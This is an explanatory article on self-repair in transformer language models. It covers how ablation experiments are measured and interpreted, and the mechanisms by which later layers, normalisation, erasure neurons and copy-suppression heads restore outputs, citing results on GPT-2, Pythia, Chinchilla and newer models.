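# Interpreting interventions on systems that restore their outputs after perturbation

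## What does it mean to intervene on part of a language model?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, without anyone specifying what each number is for. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work this out by studying the parts of trained networks. Much of their work relies on a kind of experiment also used in neuroscience. They run the network on a text, disable or alter one part of it, run it on the same text again, and compare the outputs.

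If the output changes after an intervention on a part, that suggests the part matters, but an unchanged output does not reliably show that the part is unimportant. When researchers remove a part of a transformer, later parts often produce different outputs, which can make up for some of the loss. This effect is called self-repair. Because of it, a part can contribute a lot to the output of the intact network and still look unimportant in the experiment.

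The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and the model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of over 100,000 such sentences. They traced the answer to three attention heads, small units that copy information from one position in the text to another, and named them name mover heads. The evidence that these heads supply the name is strong. They attend mostly to the right name, and the more attention a head gives a name, the more its output raises that name's score. When the researchers simulated a head attending to a single name, that name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average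 head. Yet disabling all three heads at once reduced the gap between the two names' scores by only 5%.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for the same three heads, with the gap falling by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the three together with eight heads that normally contribute little did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. So the name movers look decisive by one measure and nearly unimportant by another, though both measurements are valid. Knowing how the parts of a transformer feed into its output helps explain what each one measures.

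### The output as a sum

At each token position, the network keeps a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. The vector starts as an embedding, which is learned for the token at that position. Each layer then adds two vectors to it. One comes from attention, which uses several heads in parallel to bring in information from earlier positions. The other comes from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons that processes each position separately. Because both only add to the vector, a later part of the network can cancel what an earlier part added only by adding its negative.

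Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and stress that it does no processing of its own. They also show that the sum goes further down than whole layers. The usual description of an attention layer stacks the results of all its heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. That product equals the sum of each head's result times its own slice of the matrix, so every head in effect adds a separate vector. The same holds for single neurons in an MLP. A component, then, is anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a layer, a head, an MLP or a neuron. If r is the stream at the end of the last layer, and c₁ to cₙ are the outputs of all components at that position (with the embedding counted as one of them), then

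r = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Two steps turn r into scores. The first is a normalisation, which divides r by a number σ that measures its overall size. In the variant known as RMSNorm, σ is the root mean square of the entries of r; LayerNorm, the variant in GPT-2, also subtracts their mean. The second step multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Write w for the vector of the token of interest, with the fixed constants of the normalisation folded in. The score of that token, its logit, is

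logit = w·r / σ = (w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ) / σ

The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. So researchers usually subtract the average logit or, like Wang and colleagues, use the difference between two logits, where any constant cancels.

The formula would split the logit into one term per component, except that σ depends on r and therefore on every component. But σ has a single value on any given prompt, and recording that value and holding it fixed gives an exact division of the logit among the components.

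### Ablation

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the network on a prompt and replaces the component's output with another value. All later computation runs as usual on the altered residual stream. The weights do not change, and the network has no record of the intact run to compare with the altered one.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on an earlier component's average output as a constant offset, so removing it can disturb them in ways unrelated to the task. They found the results noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference set used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, and they averaged within each template. The average therefore preserved the sentence's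 grammar but not the information that one name occurs twice in the original prompt.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt. The component really does produce this value, but a single replacement can give a misleading result. For this reason, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studies a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, draws replacements from 15 alternative prompts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as a single operation that fixes a component's activation at some value. The methods differ only in which value they use, but that choice can change the result considerably.

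### The forward pass as a causal model

Fixing a variable at a chosen value is also the basic operation in the theory of causation developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others. The theory's central object is the structural causal model, or SCM. An SCM has outside variables, whose values come from beyond the model, and inside variables, each with a function that computes it from other variables. An intervention, written do(Z = z′), replaces the function for Z with the constant z′ and leaves all other functions unchanged.

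*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a model of two variables. X is a digit from 0 to 9, and Y is true if X is greater than 5. The intervention do(Y = true) makes Y true whatever X is, without changing X. Setting X to 8 would also make Y true, but through Y's own function. A hard intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. A soft intervention replaces it with a different function, such as "Y is true if X is at most 5", so Y can still depend on X.

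A forward pass, one run of the network from prompt to logits, fits this definition. McGrath and colleagues treat the prompt as the outside variable, the activations and logits as the inside variables, and the computations of the layers as the functions. Ablating an attention layer A is do(A = a′), where a′ is zero, an average or the output on another prompt. Each function takes its inputs from earlier stages of the computation, at the same token position or earlier ones, so the model has no loops. Geiger and colleagues note that an SCM without loops always has exactly one solution. In a transformer, the forward pass computes that solution. Every combination of prompt and intervention therefore has a definite outcome, which is not guaranteed in models with loops.

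This describes the network as an object of study, and McGrath and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming that networks learn causal models of their training data or reason causally. They also point out that the situation is unusual for causal research. An epidemiologist has to guess the causal model and can rarely intervene, whereas an interpretability researcher knows every function exactly, can read every variable and can intervene at will. The difficulty is in choosing which variables to use and working out what they mean. McGrath and colleagues use whole layers as variables. Ahmad and colleagues, who apply the same causal reading to Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, use the activations of single neurons and of other individual directions in the weights.

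### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considers a drug that gives patients headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The total effect of the drug is the difference it makes to recovery when patients choose how much aspirin to take. The direct effect is the difference it makes when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have without the drug. The indirect effect is the change in recovery when patients don't get the drug but each takes as much aspirin as they would have with it.

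In a transformer the change to one component plays the part of the drug, and the outputs of later components play the part of the aspirin. Let Y be the logit on a given prompt, and let Z be a component with the value z in the intact run and z′ after the ablation. Let M stand for all the other components, with the values m in the intact run and m′ in the run where Z has been set to z′. Then

total effect = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y

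direct effect = Y(do(Z = z′, M = m)) − Y

indirect effect = Y(do(Z = z, M = m′)) − Y

Pearl shows that the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects in linear models, but not in general. In one of his examples, a patient takes aspirin only when on a drug, and the drug works for this patient only with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin does nothing by itself. The drug cures the patient, so its total effect is not zero. But its direct effect is zero because the drug fails without aspirin, and its indirect effect is zero because aspirin fails without the drug.

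A transformer's logit is simpler because, with σ held at its original value, it is a sum of terms, and the amount a component's own term adds does not depend on what the other terms add. The total effect on the logit is therefore exactly the direct effect plus the indirect effect, however irregularly the later layers respond.

Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the researcher holds fixed. Wang and colleagues identified the name movers by path patching, which changes a head's output along some routes through the network but not others. They counted routes to the logits through the residual stream and later MLPs as direct, and held only the other attention heads fixed at their original values. McGrath and colleagues also hold the MLPs fixed. If a later MLP partly cancels a head's output, the head's direct effect will therefore be smaller by the first definition than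 by the second. In what follows, "direct" has the second, stricter meaning.

### From two measurements to self-repair

Measuring a direct effect takes very little work. Suppose that c′ replaces one component's output c in the sum for the logit, while every other term and σ keep their original values. The other terms cancel, and what remains is

direct effect = w·(c′ − c) / σ

Under zero ablation, c′ is zero, so the direct effect is −w·c / σ, the negative of the component's own term. Computing this term requires only the ordinary run. A researcher can take the vector that the component added, multiply it by the unembedding matrix and divide by the recorded σ, which is called direct logit attribution. Under resample ablation, the replacement also contributes a term, but McGrath and colleagues argue that it is usually negligible if the replacement prompts are well chosen. Only components at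 the final token position can have a direct effect, because anything computed at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head to reach the output.

Ablation measures the total effect, defined as the change in the logit when the researcher makes the substitution and lets the rest of the network recompute, including σ. McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, which was reasonable because an ablation removes the component's own term and may also spoil the input of later components.

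Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the discrepancy into a quantity:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit, the total effect, is the change in the logit of the correct next token after the ablation. Their DE is the component's own term in the sum, so ΔDE, the change in that term, is the direct effect as defined above. Their example is a head that adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablating it takes its term to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If nothing later in the network responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. Suppose it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so changes elsewhere have made up three fifths of the loss.

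In causal terms, this 0.3 is the indirect effect plus any contribution from normalisation. Normalisation can contribute because Rushing and Nanda compute every direct effect with the original σ, while the ablated network divides by a new one. The score can therefore be above zero even when no later component has changed its output.

The score means little without the sign of the head's direct effect. If the direct effect is 0.5 and ablating the head lowers the correct logit by 0.8, the score is −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, because later components contribute less to the logit without the head's output. But if the direct effect is −0.5 and ablation raises the logit by only 0.2, the score is also −0.3, even though later components have repaired the output by moving it back towards its original value. Each score also applies to only one token in one prompt, so an average near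 zero over many prompts may hide repair on some and breakage on others.

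## How much of a change do later layers undo?

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair in 2022 while checking whether they had overlooked any heads that do the same work as the name movers. They checked because each type of head they had identified came in several copies. To their surprise, the model could still do the name task without the three name movers. In the intact model, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable. Without the name movers, the gap was 5% smaller, which still makes the right name about 29 times as probable.

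They then ran path patching again on the damaged network to find out which heads now affected the logits directly. They called the eight most influential ones backup name mover heads, though the cut-off of eight was their choice. In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two mostly copy the wrong name. The MLPs showed signs of similar backup behavior, which the researchers did not study in detail. The model still did well when they removed any single MLP other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the MLPs after the first.

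The 5% is a total effect, so it doesn't isolate the backups' contribution. Gong and colleagues measured that contribution in 2026. When they removed the three name movers, the backups' combined direct contribution to the gap between the names rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and it grew as they removed more of the name movers. To check that the increase supported the answer, they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The gap fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, so other components or the normalisation presumably made up for some of this loss too.

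Such a response might follow any damage of similar severity. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 whose removal most closely matched removing the name movers in how much it hurt the answer and shifted the output. Removing these sets did not make the eight backups stand out from other heads, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model. Its controls change the network by the same amount and in the same place as an ablation, but in a way unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. Compensation depended on what the block had computed rather than on the size of the change.

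Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that sets random parts of the network's activity to zero at each step, so the network has to work without them. They left open whether the guess was right and whether backup heads occur outside the one task they studied.

### Whole layers in a larger model

A year later, McGrath and colleagues found self-repair on a different task and in their Chinchilla model, which is about 60 times the size of GPT-2 small. They had trained it without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

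They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, each a factual statement with its last part missing. In one, the missing part is the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball). They measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first, minus the average logit. They ablated every attention layer and every MLP layer in turn, at the final token position, and recorded how much each later layer contributed to that logit before and after the ablation. On average, the 15 replacements brought the ablated layer's own contribution to about zero.

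In one example from "The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations", attention layer 20 contributed much more after attention layer 18 was ablated, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This increase is the Hydra effect. Many of the later MLPs had been lowering the top token's logit, which is called erasure, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

To measure both responses together, McGrath and colleagues defined the compensatory effect. Write DEₗ for the term that layer l adds to the logit in the intact run, and DE′ₗ for the term it adds after the ablation. Then

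compensatory effect = Σ (DE′ₗ − DEₗ)

where the sum runs over all attention and MLP layers after the ablated one. The self-repair score of Rushing and Nanda is close to this quantity but also includes the effect of normalisation.

For each layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line to the compensatory effect against the layer's own contribution across all prompts. The slope gives the share of the lost contribution that later layers restore. The variance explained shows how closely individual prompts follow the line. It was highest at layer 23 of 32, at 92%, so the size of that layer's contribution on a given prompt predicts the size of the response very well. This doesn't mean that later layers undid 92% of the ablation. For the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the loss, and the slope was below one at every layer past the 13th.

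The 70% does not apply to the whole network. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect, but early layers contribute almost nothing directly to the output, so there was little direct contribution to restore. The last layers have few or no layers after them to respond. Attention layers played a considerably larger part in the response when the ablation came early, whereas at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from weaker erasure in the MLPs. The closest fit in the study is therefore mostly not the Hydra effect in the strict sense.

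### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts cover only a small part of what a language model does. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text from The Pile, a large and varied dataset used to train the Pythia models. They tested Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-7B. They mostly used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models, and fewer for Llama-7B. The output they measured was the logit of the token that actually came next in the text, whether or not the model had ranked it first.

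When Rushing and Nanda averaged over the full million tokens in Pythia-1B, many heads had a total effect smaller than their direct effect. This was true even of some heads in the last layer, where normalisation must be responsible because no later attention or MLP layer can compensate. But most heads contribute noticeably on only a few tokens, so an average over all text consists mainly of cases where a head does almost nothing. For their main comparison between models, they kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on these tokens, in every model family. The figures from this comparison therefore describe each head where it contributes most, not on typical text.

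Choosing tokens this way also determines what the sign of a score means. The head was raising the correct logit on these tokens, so a positive score means repair and a negative score means breakage. Repair and breakage can still cancel in an average, and Rushing and Nanda did not study breakage separately.

They call self-repair "imperfect" because ablating a repaired head usually still lowers the correct logit by a small but noticeable amount, which agrees with the slopes below one in the Chinchilla model. They also call it "noisy" because the amount of repair differs greatly between heads and, for the same head, between tokens. In Pythia-410M they plotted four heads on 5,000 tokens each. Two were repaired on average, but with a very wide spread. For the other two, the direct effect on a token was a poor predictor of how ablation would change the logit, although one of them had significant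 direct effects. They picked the four heads by hand, so the plots show the range of behaviour but not how common each kind is.

On some tokens, the rest of the network added back more than the ablation removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it raises that logit by 0.1, the self-repair score is 0.6, and the model does better on that token without the head.

Because of this variation, the study has no overall percentage to compare with the 70% for whole layers. Dividing the score by the head's direct effect gives misleading percentages when the direct effect is small. If a head adds 0.01 to a logit and the logit rises by 0.1 after the ablation, the calculated repair is 1,100%. A few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda had expected that removing a single head might give cleaner results than removing a layer, but it did not. Their experiments differ from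 the earlier ones in component size, text, models and choice of output token, so it is hard to say why the response was so much less regular here than at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model.

They also observed informally, without measuring it, that some heads don't seem to be repaired at all. These include previous token heads, which pass on information about the preceding token, and induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

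### Measurements on newer models

Later work suggests that induction heads do have backups. Gong and colleagues tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from six architecture families. In each, they looked for induction heads whose ablation mattered more once a first group of heads was missing. In all eight models, adding these heads to the first group gave a more complete account of the model's behaviour than adding the same number of random heads. In five, adding them also worked better than adding the next strongest induction heads. The comparison shows that compensating heads exist in newer models, but it does not measure how much of the damage they undo.

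How much later layers compensate also depends on the training data. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained transformers on different kinds of artificial data. In one, a grammar produced nested sequences, so that separate stretches of text carried evidence about the same hidden variable. In another, each token depended only on a few tokens before it. They set one layer's output to zero and measured how much more each later layer then contributed to the correct token's logit. Later layers compensated in the model trained on the nested data and in OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural language, but not in the model trained on the simpler sequences.

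Rohweder and colleagues' score is the largest average increase found in any pair of layers. It can show that compensation happens somewhere in the network, but it may be high even when there is little overall repair. They also prove a theorem that predicts more compensation than other researchers have observed. Under its assumptions, removing one of two units that supply evidence about the same variable does not lower the correct token's logit on average. In the Chinchilla and Pythia experiments, the logit usually did fall, though by less than the direct effect, so at least one of the assumptions must fail for many real components.

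These experiments all begin by damaging the network, but *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied intact models. It compared the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream with the vector that the next layer adds, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average for neighbouring layers was around −0.2, and for some pairs it was as low as −0.4. If two neighbouring vectors have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of what the first added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

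The researchers then varied how much of a layer's output reached the next layer, from none of it to twice the normal amount. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to that amount. When they removed the output, the next layer's vector could point in the same direction as the removed output, most strongly in early layers. Patrawala and colleagues caution that such extreme values don't occur in normal use, and that this reversal may have a separate cause.

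The average of a fifth also combines very different responses in different directions. The researchers approximated the next layer's response to a small change as a linear function and looked at the directions in which the first layer had written most strongly. In one group of these directions, the next layer cancelled the change almost entirely, while in the other it increased the change by about half.

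Neighbouring layers opposed each other in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. GPT-2 has backup heads, so this opposition can't be their cause. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain the exceptions, because both GPT-2 and Phi-3 include it in their design. That would link dropout to less correction between neighbouring layers, whereas the original guess about backup heads was that dropout causes compensation. OLMo 7B learned the opposition during training, since it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

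### Beyond the logit of one token

Nearly all figures for self-repair concern one logit or the difference between two. An ablation can leave that number unchanged and still alter the probabilities of other tokens. Gong and colleagues compute the variance of the logit changes across the whole vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, so a change that is equal for all tokens counts as zero. They have used this measure to find heads that become more important after an ablation, but not yet to calculate how much of the original distribution returns.

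Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false and compared the average logits of two groups of answer words. They found one neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a pair of neurons in each of the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, that supported the right verdict. When they replaced these neurons' values with those from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, the margin for the right verdict fell by 53% to 57%, even though many later neurons and other directions counteracted the change. So self-repair does not hide every important component. These figures differ from the 5% for the name movers partly because this swap reverses a signal, while an ablation only removes it.

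*Accordion* (2026) studies a model that runs some of its layers twice, and measures its average loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Removing the second-pass contributions of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by amounts that sum to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token (the nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Removing all three together raised it by only 8.07 thousandths. Components that back each other up show the opposite pattern. Removing the name movers together with their backups did more damage than the sum of the separate removals. In the looped model, a repeated layer seems to do harm when another repetition is missing, which is closer to breakage than to repair.

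A model can also recover over many tokens as it generates text. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models steered towards an irrelevant topic by a fixed vector added to the residual stream. Some of these models went off topic and then corrected themselves while the vector was still being added. The correction depended largely on the text already written, which is part of the model's input for each new token, but that text did not fully explain why the model then stayed on topic. This process differs from compensation within one forward pass, during which the model adds no new text to its input.

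All these measurements miss the effects a component has through other components, which can be among its most important. In the name task, heads called S-inhibition heads supply information that makes the name movers ignore one of the names. Suppose for simplicity that these heads have no direct effect on the logit. If later components completely replaced what such a head supplies, ablating it would leave the logit unchanged, and its self-repair score would be zero, the same as for a head that does nothing. Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation of their study, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether later layers also restore the information that an ablated layer would have passed on.

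Gong and colleagues come closest to an answer. They removed groups of heads, including the S-inhibition heads, and then froze other heads one at a time at their intact outputs. The further drop in performance shows how much repair each head carries. It doesn't give the share of the lost information that the network restores, because that would require knowing how far the output would have fallen without repair. For a direct contribution, that fall can be calculated from the sum of terms in the logit. For a contribution that passes through other heads, researchers would first have to decide which later changes are repair and which are the normal way the signal reaches the output. None of these studies includes the leading commercial models of 2026, so the known percentages come from much smaller or older systems.

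## Which parts of the network do the undoing?

After an ablation, a logit can recover in several ways. Later components may stop cancelling what the missing component used to write, or they may write more in support of the same token. The final normalisation also changes, because it divides by the size of the residual stream, which has lost a term. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured all three effects together on the name task in GPT-2 XL, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. They zeroed the ten heads that added most to the logit gap between the two names, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of that gap. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that had been lowering the right name's score and now lowered it less. All other heads and MLPs contributed a net 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

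### Normalisation

Suppose a researcher ablates a head in the last layer, so that no later component can respond. The head's output changes from c to c′, the stream changes from r to r + c′ − c, and its size changes from σ to σ′. The new logit is

w·(r + c′ − c) / σ′ = (σ/σ′) × [w·r/σ + w·(c′ − c)/σ]

Inside the brackets, the first term is the old logit and the second is the change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE. Subtracting the old logit from both sides gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive (they write S for σ):

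Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × ΔDE

If the ablation makes the stream smaller, σ/σ′ is above one, and the first term scales up the original logit. For example, if the correct token has a logit of 15, a head contributed 0.5 of it, and σ/σ′ is 1.02, then the first term adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5, so 0.29 of the loss is recovered without any component changing its output.

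The logits here are measured from their average, so negative logits fall further. Normalisation thus widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, regardless of what the missing head did. It restores more when the measured quantity is larger. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15, but only 0.07 to the gap of 3.56 between the two names in GPT-2 small. This may be why normalisation matters little in the GPT-2 XL experiment, where it never restored more than 0.21 logits and made things slightly worse once Gupta and colleagues had removed more than about 140 heads.

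The stream usually shrinks for a geometric reason. σ is proportional to the length of r, and removing c changes the squared length as follows:

|r − c|² = |r|² − |c|² − 2c·(r − c)

The result is shorter than r unless the rest of the stream, r − c, points well away from c. It is shortest when other components write in the same direction as the head. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is common on tokens where a head strongly supports the right answer, because other components are then likely to support it too. Zero ablation puts nothing in place of c, whereas resample ablation puts in another vector, whose length can offset part of the shrinkage.

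They checked this on one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The residual stream shrank on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer could even raise the correct logit when the head had been supporting it. Both heads were chosen as clear examples. For one head in GPT-2 small, the three kinds of ablation changed σ by similar amounts.

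For a broader estimate, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs, and assigned the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. In many layers of many models, this remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect (not 30% of the self-repair). The figure is rough, and they call it a "directional metric". It covers only the top 2% of tokens for each head, and they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging because some values were enormous.

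Ahmad and colleagues later found a much smaller role for normalisation. In each of three models, they changed the neurons that carry the model's true-or-false verdict and examined one later neuron whose contribution to the verdict then rose. Normalisation could account for at most 4.5% of the rise. In half of their twelve comparisons, it should have lowered the contribution.

Part of the difference comes from the intervention. Ahmad and colleagues didn't delete anything. They moved each neuron's value towards its value on the opposite statement, and then beyond it, up to four times the natural difference between the two statements. If v is the vector that a neuron writes and a is the change in its activation, the squared length of the stream changes by

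2a(r·v) + a²|v|²

plus whatever later components add in response. The first term is negative here, because the new signal opposes what is already in the stream. But the second grows with the square of a, so a large enough change makes the stream longer and every logit smaller. On true statements, the largest change lengthened the stream by about 8% in Gemma and 12% in Qwen. In Llama, where the researchers changed one neuron instead of two, it shrank.

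The two percentages also have different denominators. Rushing and Nanda measured the amplification of the whole logit as a percentage of one head's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues measured the amplification of one neuron's contribution as a percentage of the total change in that contribution. Their three neurons opposed the verdict at first and supported it after a large enough change, and rescaling cannot turn a negative contribution positive. So the low figure does not contradict the high one. Ahmad and colleagues say that normalisation is part of self-repair when researchers delete components, and that deletion experiments need to control for it.

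### Erasure neurons

When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in the Chinchilla model, the late MLPs lowered the top token's logit less than before. Rushing and Nanda traced this kind of response to single neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7, so together they add 0.3. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron loses the input it was responding to, and both contributions disappear. The logit falls by only 0.3, although the head's direct effect was 1, and the difference of 0.7 counts as self-repair.

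In this example, the head's net effect on the logit was only 0.3 even before the ablation, so no component has taken over its work. This holds only if the neuron's output depends on the head. If an earlier component drove both, the −0.7 would remain after the ablation and the logit would fall by the full 1.

To look for such neurons, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the second-to-last layer of Pythia-160M and examined how the last MLP layer responded. For each of the tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most, they selected the neuron with the largest repair. That neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always supported the correct token, so measuring only whole layers would not have revealed the erasure inside it.

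A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In the last MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron restored at least 10% of one late head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where that head contributed most. Rushing and Nanda also noticed, but did not systematically measure, that the few strongest neurons together often accounted for nearly all of the layer's repair.

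Comparing the strongest neurons' repair with the layer's total can mislead, because the total is a net figure. By one estimate, about 60% of the neurons hardly changed, while the other 40% made mostly small changes that partly cancelled one another. The strongest few can therefore sum to more than 100% of the total. Ranking thousands of neurons by their response on each token also guarantees that the top ones look impressive. Not all of these top neurons are erasure neurons. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron typically had a negative contribution.

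The neurons also change from one text to the next. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens where the head was most repaired, although the same ones often recurred within a single prompt. A researcher therefore can't switch off erasure by freezing one fixed set of neurons. Rushing and Nanda suggest these may be suppression neurons, a type known from other work, each of which lowers the probability of a group of related tokens. Different texts would then involve different neurons.

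### Copy suppression

Attention heads can erase too. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses the best-understood case in detail, a head in GPT-2 small called L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that "love" will come next, because it has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more probable.

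Much of the evidence comes directly from the head's weights. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten the head suppresses most. For 95.72%, when the stream contains a prediction of the token, the head attends most strongly to an earlier occurrence of the same token. The researchers then kept only the head's attention to tokens that the model was already predicting, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. On ordinary web text, this reduced head reproduced 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the model's predictions.

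Copy suppression leads to self-repair in the same way as an erasure neuron. In the name task, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", and L10H7 and a second head, L11H10, then lower it. Without the name movers, "Mary" is predicted less strongly, so the two heads subtract less. McDougall and colleagues found that the two heads accounted for 39% of the repair by later attention heads, which excludes repair by the MLPs and normalisation. L11H10 can also compensate for L10H7. Ablating L10H7 leaves the copied token more strongly predicted, so L11H10 has more to suppress.

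Backup heads account for much of the rest, and they respond in the opposite way to copy-suppressing heads. When a name mover copies a name, its output draws the copy-suppressing heads' attention to that name and turns the backup heads' attention away from it. Removing the name mover reverses both shifts, so the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it more. In an example from Gong and colleagues, one backup head already directed 0.29 of its attention to the right name in the intact model but added only 0.07 to the gap between the names. After they removed the name movers, it added 0.21.

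McDougall and colleagues tested whether backup heads respond to the direction in the name movers' output that raises the correct name's logit. They passed the effects of an ablation to later heads with that direction left out, which made little difference to most backup heads. Even the copy-suppressing heads depended on the direction only in part. The backup heads must therefore respond to something else in the name movers' output, which remains unidentified.

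The contribution of copy suppression depends on model size. Gupta and colleagues tested six Pythia models on the name task, removing enough heads from each to reduce the direct contribution by 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than was lost. In the largest, with 12 billion, the gap between the names still fell by about 0.38 logits.

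In the smallest model, when intact, copy-suppressing heads reduced the gap by about 1.1 logits, or 25% of its final size, compared with 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the largest. Damage weakened this suppression, which offset nearly three quarters of the loss in the smallest model and little more than a tenth in the largest. In a further test with slightly greater damage, backup from other attention heads offset about 80% of the remaining loss in the smallest model and about 9% in the largest. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much these two mechanisms repair in large ones, at least for this task. The OPT family of models showed a similar trend.

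McDougall and colleagues offer several speculative explanations for why copy-suppressing heads form. One is that the heads keep the model from becoming too confident. Removing L10H7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Another is that they correct earlier components that copy repeated words too readily. A third is that they may counteract GPT-2's tendency to repeat the current token, which arises because the model uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. But weaker copy suppression also occurs in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices. In all three explanations, the heads are useful to the intact model, and self-repair is a side effect.

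### Correction between neighbouring layers

Erasure neurons and copy suppression both act on the logit of a particular token. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers oppose each other in five of seven model families. This opposition applies to everything a layer writes, including information that only later layers use. It occurs mainly in the first two thirds of the network, whereas the erasing MLPs in the Chinchilla model come late.

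An average cosine similarity near −0.2 is far from chance. For two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The outputs of real layers are less varied than random vectors, so the researchers also compared neighbouring layers' outputs on different tokens and found a standard deviation of about 0.033, still small next to 0.2. Two OLMo 2 models developed the opposition during pretraining, as OLMo 7B did, so it is neither built into the architecture nor a product of fine-tuning.

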